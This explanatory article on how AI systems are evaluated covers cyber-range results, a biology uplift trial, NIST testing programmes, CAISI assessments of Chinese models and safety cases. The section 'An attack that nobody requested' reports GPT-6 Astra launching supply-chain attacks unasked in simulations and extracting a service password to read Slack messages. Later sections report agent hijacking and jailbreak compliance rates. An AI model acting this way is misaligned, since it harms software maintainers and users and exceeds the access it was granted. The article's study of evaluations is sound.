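Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1 per cent. Recent models broke the customer service rules less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

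Reliability would stop being a separate concern if models became perfectly accurate, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The researchers accept this but point out that agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. A more serious limitation is that they used only one harness for each benchmark, and 26 tasks is very few. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so later models may not fit the pattern. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which builds on this work, warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the grader.

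### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Small failure rates add up in long jobs. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step job about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), if the steps are independent and one failure ruins the job.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for ten steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

A test of single steps can make an agent look nearly ready for a job that it usually fails. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives too low a figure for the whole job if the agent notices its mistakes and tries again, or if its failures cluster in the same few runs. If the agent failed each step 10 per cent of the time, but always in the same runs, it would complete the whole job 90 per cent of the time.

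How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant but should not work unattended. If the housing agency's agent drafts letters for staff to approve, a bad draft wastes a few minutes, but a tenant may act on a bad letter if the agent sends it without approval.

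### A cyber range without defenders

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that people or AI agents can attack without harming anyone. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

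With ten attempts each, the 95 per cent intervals run from about 7 to 65 per cent for the first version and from about 26 to 88 per cent for the second, so the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. However, the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, so the improvement was probably real. If so, a government still relying on the April result a month later would have underestimated a model with the same name.

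The range lacked defences that a real company might have, such as security tools and staff to monitor the network and stop attacks. The model was not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts, whereas a real security team might have disconnected the machine the model was using. The test also began with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks from the inside, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

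Other test conditions may have made the model look weaker than it was. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. The first version also failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

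AISI plans to add software that detects attacks on individual machines, monitoring, and staff or systems that respond during an attack to its test ranges. This should make the results more relevant to well-defended companies and more useful for comparing the best models, since undefended ranges will soon be too easy for them.

### An attack that nobody requested

In the cyber range, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told the model to attack. It used a different kind of test to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out a *supply-chain attack* without being asked. This means tampering with software that other people rely on, for example by slipping malicious code into a free library. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks unasked in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

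A rate from a simulation like this applies to one kind of situation, not to all of the model's jobs or even all of its security jobs. To estimate the rate in real use, we would also need to know how often the model ends up in a similar situation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model attacked in 30 per cent of the runs and that one real job in 10,000 put it in a similar situation. If it behaved as it did in the simulation, about 30 jobs in a million would include an attack. The number could be lower if the testers had switched off filters that the developer uses in practice. The model might also behave differently with real targets if it had recognised the simulation as a test.

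*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes another simulation, which covered 54,218 tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 times for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Astra extracted a service password and used it to read Slack messages.

A buyer who saw only one of these simulations could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer for a particular job. Astra may well behave better than Sol in ordinary office work and worse in tasks that involve hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

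### A trial with 153 beginners

By 2025, leading AI models were outperforming experts on written biology tests, including questions about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. This raised the worry that AI could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that scored well on such tests also helped beginners do laboratory work.

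The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

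The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

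The trial was so imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. Given the low success rate in the internet group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining the data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few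 people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary result.

The written tests had suggested that the models would help much more than this. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Growing cells also takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so some of them probably missed help the models could have given.

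The trial is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but much less so about a skilled person or a newer model. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial also differed from real use because they provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. Someone working alone would have to obtain the equipment and combine the steps.

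### NIST's three levels of testing

An eight-week laboratory trial is too expensive to repeat for every new model. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) uses shorter tests with people to study how AI applications behave in context. Developers submit their applications voluntarily, and NIST (2024) planned three levels of testing:

- In *model testing*, the testers send the application a fixed set of prompts.
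- In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules.
- In *field testing*, people use it for a realistic task.

The pilot covered three everyday tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal and planning a trip. These stood in for more serious risks. An application that reveals a plot twist, for example, might also reveal private information. NIST (2025) reports on 508 conversations, which people assessed for problems. The example results below are risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

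| Level of testing | Application A, trip planning | Application B, television | Application C, meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

A developer who ran only the fixed prompts would have been too optimistic about Application B and probably too pessimistic about Application C, the meal planner. The meal planner's high risk score came from a script of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. The prompts included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for the food "the more raw, the better", followed by a question about whether there should be cheese. Few real conversations go like that. In field testing, users gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, while the annotators who read their conversations gave it 3.56. The two groups answered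 different questions, but the users may also have missed some problems.

Annotators also found the conversations hard to judge. In one set of judgements, they found a broken rule 185 times, found none 445 times and could not tell 111 times. The scores don't have margins of error yet, though NIST is working on them. Even the field testers were only imagining that they wanted a meal or a trip, so they might have read a recipe less carefully than if they had been about to feed the dish to a child with an allergy.

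### Tailored tests and what they cost

NIST's August 2026 draft, AI 200-2, sets out a method for building tailored assessments called the TEVV-Athlon, after test, evaluation, verification and validation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes it as a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. For example, a housing agency could collect data on privacy by using a role-play with tenants as an event and a program that searches the transcripts as a tool. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, thinks the method could be useful for managers who rely on checklists.

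Because the framework is flexible, two agencies could both follow it carefully and still choose different tasks, users and graders. If one then reported a score of 94 per cent and the other 90 per cent, nobody could tell from the scores which chatbot was better. NIST's own pilot had the same problem. Each column in the table above represents a different application and a different task, so NIST warns against comparing the columns.

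Keeping conditions the same also has a drawback. In its narrower cyber tests, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. An agency with enough money could run a short common test for comparison and a tailored one to help decide whether to release a model, but it should report the two scores separately.

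### Monitoring after release

A tailored test can still go out of date when the grant rules or the model change. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined for NIST why AI systems are hard to monitor in use. The report drew on three workshops with more than 200 experts and a review of 87 papers, according to the software vendor Airia (*NIST AI 800-4*, 2026).

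The news brief *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists the report's six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the housing chatbot, functionality could include whether the answers still match the grant rules, and human factors could include whether staff have stopped checking them. The report organises the problems but does not offer a finished method. NIST lists open questions, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

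Simple arithmetic shows why those two questions are difficult. Suppose the chatbot has 200 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of 1,000. If staff read 20 random conversations a day, they will take 50 days on average to find the first case. An automated monitor that reads every conversation and catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones will find a case in about six days. But if it also wrongly flags 4 per cent of the harmless conversations, it will raise about eight false alarms a day, and staff will have to read roughly 50 of them for every real case.

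## Comparing results between platforms and countries

Suppose a housing agency is choosing between two chatbots. One scored 92 per cent on a privacy test in Singapore, and the other scored 81 per cent on a different privacy test in London. The agency can't tell from these scores which chatbot protects tenants better, because the London test may be harder.

### What has to match

| Condition | A mismatch that could change the score |
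|---|---|
| Property tested | One test counts leaks of personal data, the other counts any unsuitable reply |
| Items | One set has harder questions |
| Language | One laboratory asks in English, the other in Telugu |
| Model version | The supplier updates the model between the two tests |
| Safeguards | One laboratory switches the filters off |
| Harness | One allows an agent 300 messages per task, the other 100 |
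| Grader | One accepts a warning followed by partial instructions, the other doesn't |
| Statistical method | One reports the average run, the other the best of five |

Testers can change one test condition on purpose to see how it affects the results. For example, to find out how a model's answers differ between English and Japanese, they change the language and keep everything else the same. If the model version changes too, they can't tell which change caused a difference in the answers.

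CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight (downloadable) model from a Beijing company, shows how much a prompt can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 were at most about 2 points apart on each of the three tests.

### Repeating a run, reproducing it and agreeing on the conclusion

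A laboratory *repeats* a run when it tests the same system again with the same setup. Another laboratory *reproduces* the run when it follows the same procedure on its own machines and gets a similar score. Two laboratories *agree on the conclusion* when they reach the same judgement, such as that a chatbot passes, even if their scores are not similar. Similar scores can also lead to different conclusions. If one laboratory scores a chatbot at 88 per cent and the other at 91, both would pass it at a mark of 85, but only the second would pass it at a mark of 90.

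Even an exact repeat of a test rarely gives the same score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the host groups requests. If two laboratories each run a 1,000-item test once on a chatbot that passes 200 of the items half the time and gives consistent results on the rest, their scores will differ by chance by up to about 2 percentage points in 95 per cent of cases. A difference of 5 points would suggest that their setups weren't the same.

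GLM-5.2 received two different scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's assessment, dated 8 July 2026, reported 21.4 per cent (±0.9). About two weeks later, CAISI and the UK institute published a score of 24 per cent. Neither report gives a reason for the difference, which a change in settings or in the number of runs could explain. The best American models scored more than twice as high in both reports, so the conclusion was the same.

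### Three joint exercises

The international network of government institutes has run three joint exercises to improve its testing methods. In the first, in November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, they used three public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about short passages) and MMMLU (knowledge questions in several languages). They ran these with both Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. The exercise showed that multilingual testing was feasible but that the participants needed to align their methods. Two programs can produce different scores for the same model on the same benchmark if they word the prompts or mark the answers differently.

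Singapore led the second exercise, which began in February 2025. The other participants were Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, but some languages had only part of it.

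Singapore ran the tests in every language with the same software and gave all the human markers the same guide. One language model graded all the answers, and people then checked its grades. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. Japan and Australia independently ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments.

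The share of acceptable answers exceeded 80 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) to argue that safety training can weaken outside English. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because three of the harm categories had just 100 prompts per language, which gives a score of 80 per cent a margin of about ±8 points.

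Some of the gap may also come from the test itself. A literal translation can leave an English name in a Korean prompt, which then tests how the model handles mixed languages. Human markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, which would make them more natural but harder to compare with the English ones.

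This exercise also covered cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes wrote before it changed its name, reports more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks for agents.

In the third exercise, in 2025, the same nine participants moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Singapore led this strand, and the UK led a separate one on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

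In the fraud and leaks strand, the testers gave two agents the same tasks and the same simulated tools. Some of the original datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, so an agent could get different replies each time. The testers rewrote those tools by hand to keep the replies the same in every language. They also used two language models as graders, because the previous exercise had only one and they had nothing to compare it with. The developer of one grader claimed support only for English, so that grader's verdicts in other languages needed particular care.

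The marking rules also affect comparisons. If a user asks for a fake passport, the agent passes only by refusing outright. If the user makes a legitimate request and the agent finds a hidden malicious instruction in a file, refusing the whole job counts as a failure. Markers label a response "NA" if they cannot judge it, for example because of a technical fault, but these responses are still included in the total used to calculate the pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 60 tasks out of 100, fails 25 and has technical faults on 15. Its pass rate is 60 per cent, but it would be 71 per cent if the 15 faulty tasks were excluded. An agent that often crashes in Hindi could therefore look less safe in Hindi when it is only less reliable.

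Seah and colleagues measure a *discrepancy rate*, the share of judged tasks on which human markers and the grading models gave different pass or fail verdicts. The markers could see the models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree and made the rate too low.

### Linking two tests through a shared model

Laboratories that use different tests can compare results if at least one model has taken both. Suppose a reference chatbot scores 90 per cent on the Singapore test and 70 per cent on the London test. To measure how much harder the London test is, testers convert each score *p* into *log-odds*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

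| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference chatbot | 90%, log-odds 2.197 | 70%, log-odds 0.847 |
| Chatbot tested only in London | To be estimated | 81%, log-odds 1.450 |

The calculation has three steps:

- Test B is harder by 2.197 − 0.847 = 1.350.
- The London chatbot's expected log-odds on A are 1.450 + 1.350 = 2.800.
- Its expected score on A is 1 / (1 + e^−2.800), or about 94 per cent.

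The chatbot with 81 per cent in London therefore outranks the one with 92 per cent in Singapore.

This assumes that both tests measure the same property and that the items within each test are equally difficult. Suppose instead that 8 per cent of the items on test A have wrong answer keys, so that no chatbot can score more than 92 per cent. The reference chatbot must then have passed nearly 98 per cent of the sound items. Repeating the calculation with only the sound items gives the London chatbot about 91 per cent on A as a whole, which puts it below its rival.

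The London chatbot's lead could also be due to chance. If each test has 1,000 independent items, the lead is 0.36 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 per cent margin of ±0.37, which gives the agency some evidence for choosing that chatbot, but not much. Adding reference models would reduce the margin. It would also expose a bad link between the tests. If a second reference model did much better on test B than on test A, the two tests would probably be measuring different things.

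CAISI links many models and benchmarks in a similar way. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. NIST reports 1,260 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If one scale can describe both models, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, describes the first. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

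The second report, in December 2025, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement. The model solved 40 per cent of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent.

In its third report, in May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement, as CAISI's comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 shows:

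| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |

CAISI keeps PortBench private, so contamination is less likely. But PortBench tests how well a model rewrites programs, while GPQA tests how well it answers science questions, so a model can do worse on PortBench without having memorised any GPQA questions.

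CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 roughly matched a model released six months earlier in overall ability and one released four months earlier in cyber ability. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* a separate UK finding that the cyber gap between open and closed models shrank this year. That finding is compatible with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek, which was an average over five fields.

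CAISI also tests security. In its 2025 report, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it, but when CAISI used an automated search to find new attacks, the model was easier to hijack than closed American models. It refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests but never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step. A tester who used only the 30 requests would have concluded that its safeguards were good.

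### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Last Ones is a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to take over.

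| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest American models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

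The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider interval than the other models' estimates. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in one piece of software, V8, and a model that is weak on V8 might do better against a badly configured database.

The institutes switched off the American models' external filters, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results are therefore a fair comparison of the models' abilities, but they do not show how much help an ordinary user could get from each model. A criminal with public access might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

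### Criticism of the evaluations

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's 2025 report a "political hit piece disguised as science" and points out that it contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave critics a reason for suspicion when he declared in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's claim that attackers could easily hijack an agent doesn't depend on finding a backdoor, and anyone with the downloaded models can test it.

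A more technical objection is that CAISI's security tests of GLM-5.2 ran the closed American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models without added filters. CAISI did this because it is how people would get each model, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters with it. That makes sense for a buyer who plans to use the models as they come, but a company that adds its own filters would need another test. CAISI also warns that the Chinese developers' own online services could give different results.

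CAISI has a stronger answer to the charge of choosing favourable tests. It committed to its full set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result that favoured DeepSeek. However, GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the cost comparison, because CAISI excluded those that were significantly weaker or more expensive per token. The result is therefore little evidence about costs in general.

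Other critics want CAISI to publish more. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then went unpublished for months.

The former official also writes that CAISI has found Chinese models becoming more aligned with the Communist Party with every release. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't support this. CAISI found that the model matched about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, much like an earlier DeepSeek model, and only 7 per cent in English. CAISI had also added questions since its first report and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

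### Two correct scores for "safety"

The Kimi result helps explain why American and Chinese testers can give the same model very different scores. China's standard treats harm to the national image as a safety risk, while CAISI marks a model down for agreeing with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

Suppose a Chinese and an American assessor put the same 100 questions to two chatbots, 80 on privacy and fraud and 20 on China's political history. Both chatbots handle 76 of the first 80 well. On the other 20, chatbot X always gives the official Chinese account and chatbot Y always criticises it. The Chinese assessor could give X 96 per cent and Y 76, while the American assessor, if they combined all the questions into one score, could give X 76 and Y 96. The assessors agree on the privacy and fraud questions, so the difference comes entirely from how they mark the 20 political ones.

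Testing in different languages could widen the gap between assessors' results. An assessor who questioned Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would have found far less censorship than one who questioned it in Chinese, even if both used the same grading rules.

### Common tests, common software and recognised laboratories

A common test set gives every model the same questions, so testers can compare two models item by item. But two laboratories can still use different filters, languages or graders, and a model may have been trained on the questions in a public set.

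Shared software removes some of the other differences. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and adjusted the agent's setup to match the public version closely, so another laboratory with Inspect could run nearly the same procedure. That laboratory would still need the same settings and the same form of the model. For example, CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. Sharing software also carries a risk, because if the grader is faulty, every laboratory will get the same wrong result and their agreement will look like confirmation.

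Under *mutual recognition*, a country accepts results from another country's approved laboratories without repeating the tests. This would save developers from paying for the same test in each country. It could be especially useful for secret test sets, because laboratories could share results without sharing the questions. Before agreeing to it, the countries could send the same model and questions to every laboratory and check that the scores differ by no more than chance would explain.

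Recognition establishes that a laboratory ran a test competently, but it can't make two definitions of safety the same. A writer in Just Security proposes regular joint assessments by allied governments, and American standards that cover hijacking, jailbreaks, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Other governments could probably accept a hijacking test without much argument, but they would have to agree on who the adversary was before accepting a test of ideological alignment.

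## From a test report to a claim of safety

A test report gives the housing agency a score, but the agency has to decide whether to let tenants use the chatbot. That decision requires *assurance*, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, for a stated use and period. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a guide for UK public bodies, separates three jobs that people often confuse. Testing produces evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives people confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable.

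### What the agency has to write down

"The chatbot is safe" is too vague to check. A better *claim* would be "From 1 March to 31 August, version 3.2 of the chatbot will not disclose one tenant's personal data to anybody else." It specifies a version, a period and a harm, so somebody could prove it wrong.

The *evidence* might include test results, technical checks and records from a trial. The agency also needs an *argument* that connects the evidence to the claim, and this is usually the weakest part. Suppose the chatbot refused every request for personal data in a test. That supports the claim only if tenants' requests are similar to those in the test, the website runs the version the testers used, and the grader recognised every disclosure. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence.

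The agency should also list the *conditions of use*, for example that the chatbot answers only in English and reads only the published grant rules. Finally, it should list the *events that void the claim*, such as a new model from the supplier, a connection to the tenancy database or a confirmed leak. After any of these, staff should stop relying on the old score until someone has checked whether it still applies.

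Engineers in rail, aviation and nuclear power have long written arguments like this, called safety cases. A short one for a chatbot could fit on two pages.

### A chatbot that passed a refusal test

Suppose the supplier gives the chatbot the refusal test from China's standard, using 300 questions that a model should refuse. The chatbot refuses 291 of them, or 97 per cent. The pass mark is 285, so it passes.

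The 95 per cent interval for the chatbot's true refusal rate runs from about 94 to 98.5 per cent. The chatbot clearly refuses most questions of this kind, but the result doesn't quite show that its true rate is above 95 per cent, which would have required 293 refusals.

A bigger problem is what the questions cover. The Standardization Administration of China requires this question bank to cover 17 risks, all of them under "socialist core values" or discrimination, and none of them is privacy. A builder may add privacy questions, such as what a neighbour earns, but the chatbot could also pass without being asked any.

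| What the agency wants to know | What the refusal score contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot refuse openly improper requests? | Good evidence, for this version and questions like these | A new test after each update |
| Can it reveal tenants' records? | Little or nothing | A check of its access controls |
| Can an attacker trick it? | Very little | Attacks designed for this chatbot |
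| Does it give correct advice about grants? | Nothing | A field trial, with staff checking the answers |
| Does it turn away people with legitimate questions? | Nothing | The separate test for refusing too much, and the field trial |
| Is it still behaving well in June? | Nothing | Monitoring and incident records |

For the privacy claim, access controls matter more than a few extra points on the refusal test. At 200 conversations a day, the chatbot has about 73,000 a year. If one in 1,000 includes a request for another tenant's details, and the chatbot refuses 97 per cent of those, it will comply about twice a year. But if its account can't open tenancy records, it has no records to disclose. A tester can check this by logging in with the chatbot's account and trying to open the records. The tester should also search the documents that the chatbot can read, in case one contains a tenant's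 name.

Incident records can also mislead because some leaks go unnoticed. Suppose the agency hears of no leaks in the first 90 days, or 18,000 conversations. If it would have noticed every leak, the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate is about one in 6,000. However, the neighbour whose income appears in a reply isn't part of the conversation and will probably never find out. If the agency would notice only one leak in ten, the bound rises to about one in 600. Using a program to search the replies for personal data would give better evidence than waiting for complaints, although NIST AI 800-4 lists difficulties with such monitoring.

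### What official bodies do with the results

Governments use test results for quite different purposes, and a "pass" in one country may have no legal meaning in another.

| Official use | Who tests | Is testing required? | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service filing, China | The provider, with review by regulators | Yes, for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Completing the filing, which allows the provider to offer the service |
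| Federal procurement through USAi, United States | The General Services Administration and other agencies, with methods from CAISI | No required test announced | Nothing automatic; officials can use the results when they buy |
| Conformity assessment of high-risk systems, EU | Usually the provider; an independent body in some cases | Yes, once the duties apply | A CE mark and sale in the EU, if the other requirements are met |
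| Duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, EU | The provider, plus outside evaluators under the code of practice | Yes, though following the code is voluntary | No certificate; the results help to show compliance |
| AI Verify and Moonshot, Singapore | The developer | No | No official permission |
| Public-sector guidance, UK | Government teams, sometimes with outside assessors | The guide sets a baseline, but departments can adapt it | Evidence for a decision by senior officials |
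| Public-sector guidance, Australia | Government agencies | "Must" for some tests, "should" for others | No stated pass mark or permission |

China links assessment to release most directly. Companies file generative AI services with the national regulator, but if an application uses somebody else's filed model, they register it with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications by 31 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives 796 filed services and 481 registered applications for the end of February, so the number of registered applications almost doubled in eight months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that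 these figures are not counts of models or companies.

Permission can be narrow. Apple received approval to offer its AI service on iPhones in China in July 2026, and *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports a further registration for tablets and laptops in November. Regulators may take down a public service that hasn't filed, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

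An application that registers, such as the assistant for Beijing's citizen hotline, relies partly on another company's work. According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), such an application normally avoids a full review of the original model's training, but its provider still needs safety and privacy measures. If our housing agency built its chatbot on a filed model, the filing would not cover the agency's own documents or who could read its database.

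In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi, where federal employees can try AI models before their agencies buy them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced in March that CAISI would help develop evaluation methods for the platform. According to GSA's announcement, CAISI supplies tools and advice, GSA evaluates the models, and together they write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. They also plan hands-on tests in real federal work, which could reveal problems that a benchmark misses. Neither announcement mentions a pass mark or a certificate. The cyber review under Executive Order 14409 is a separate, voluntary arrangement.

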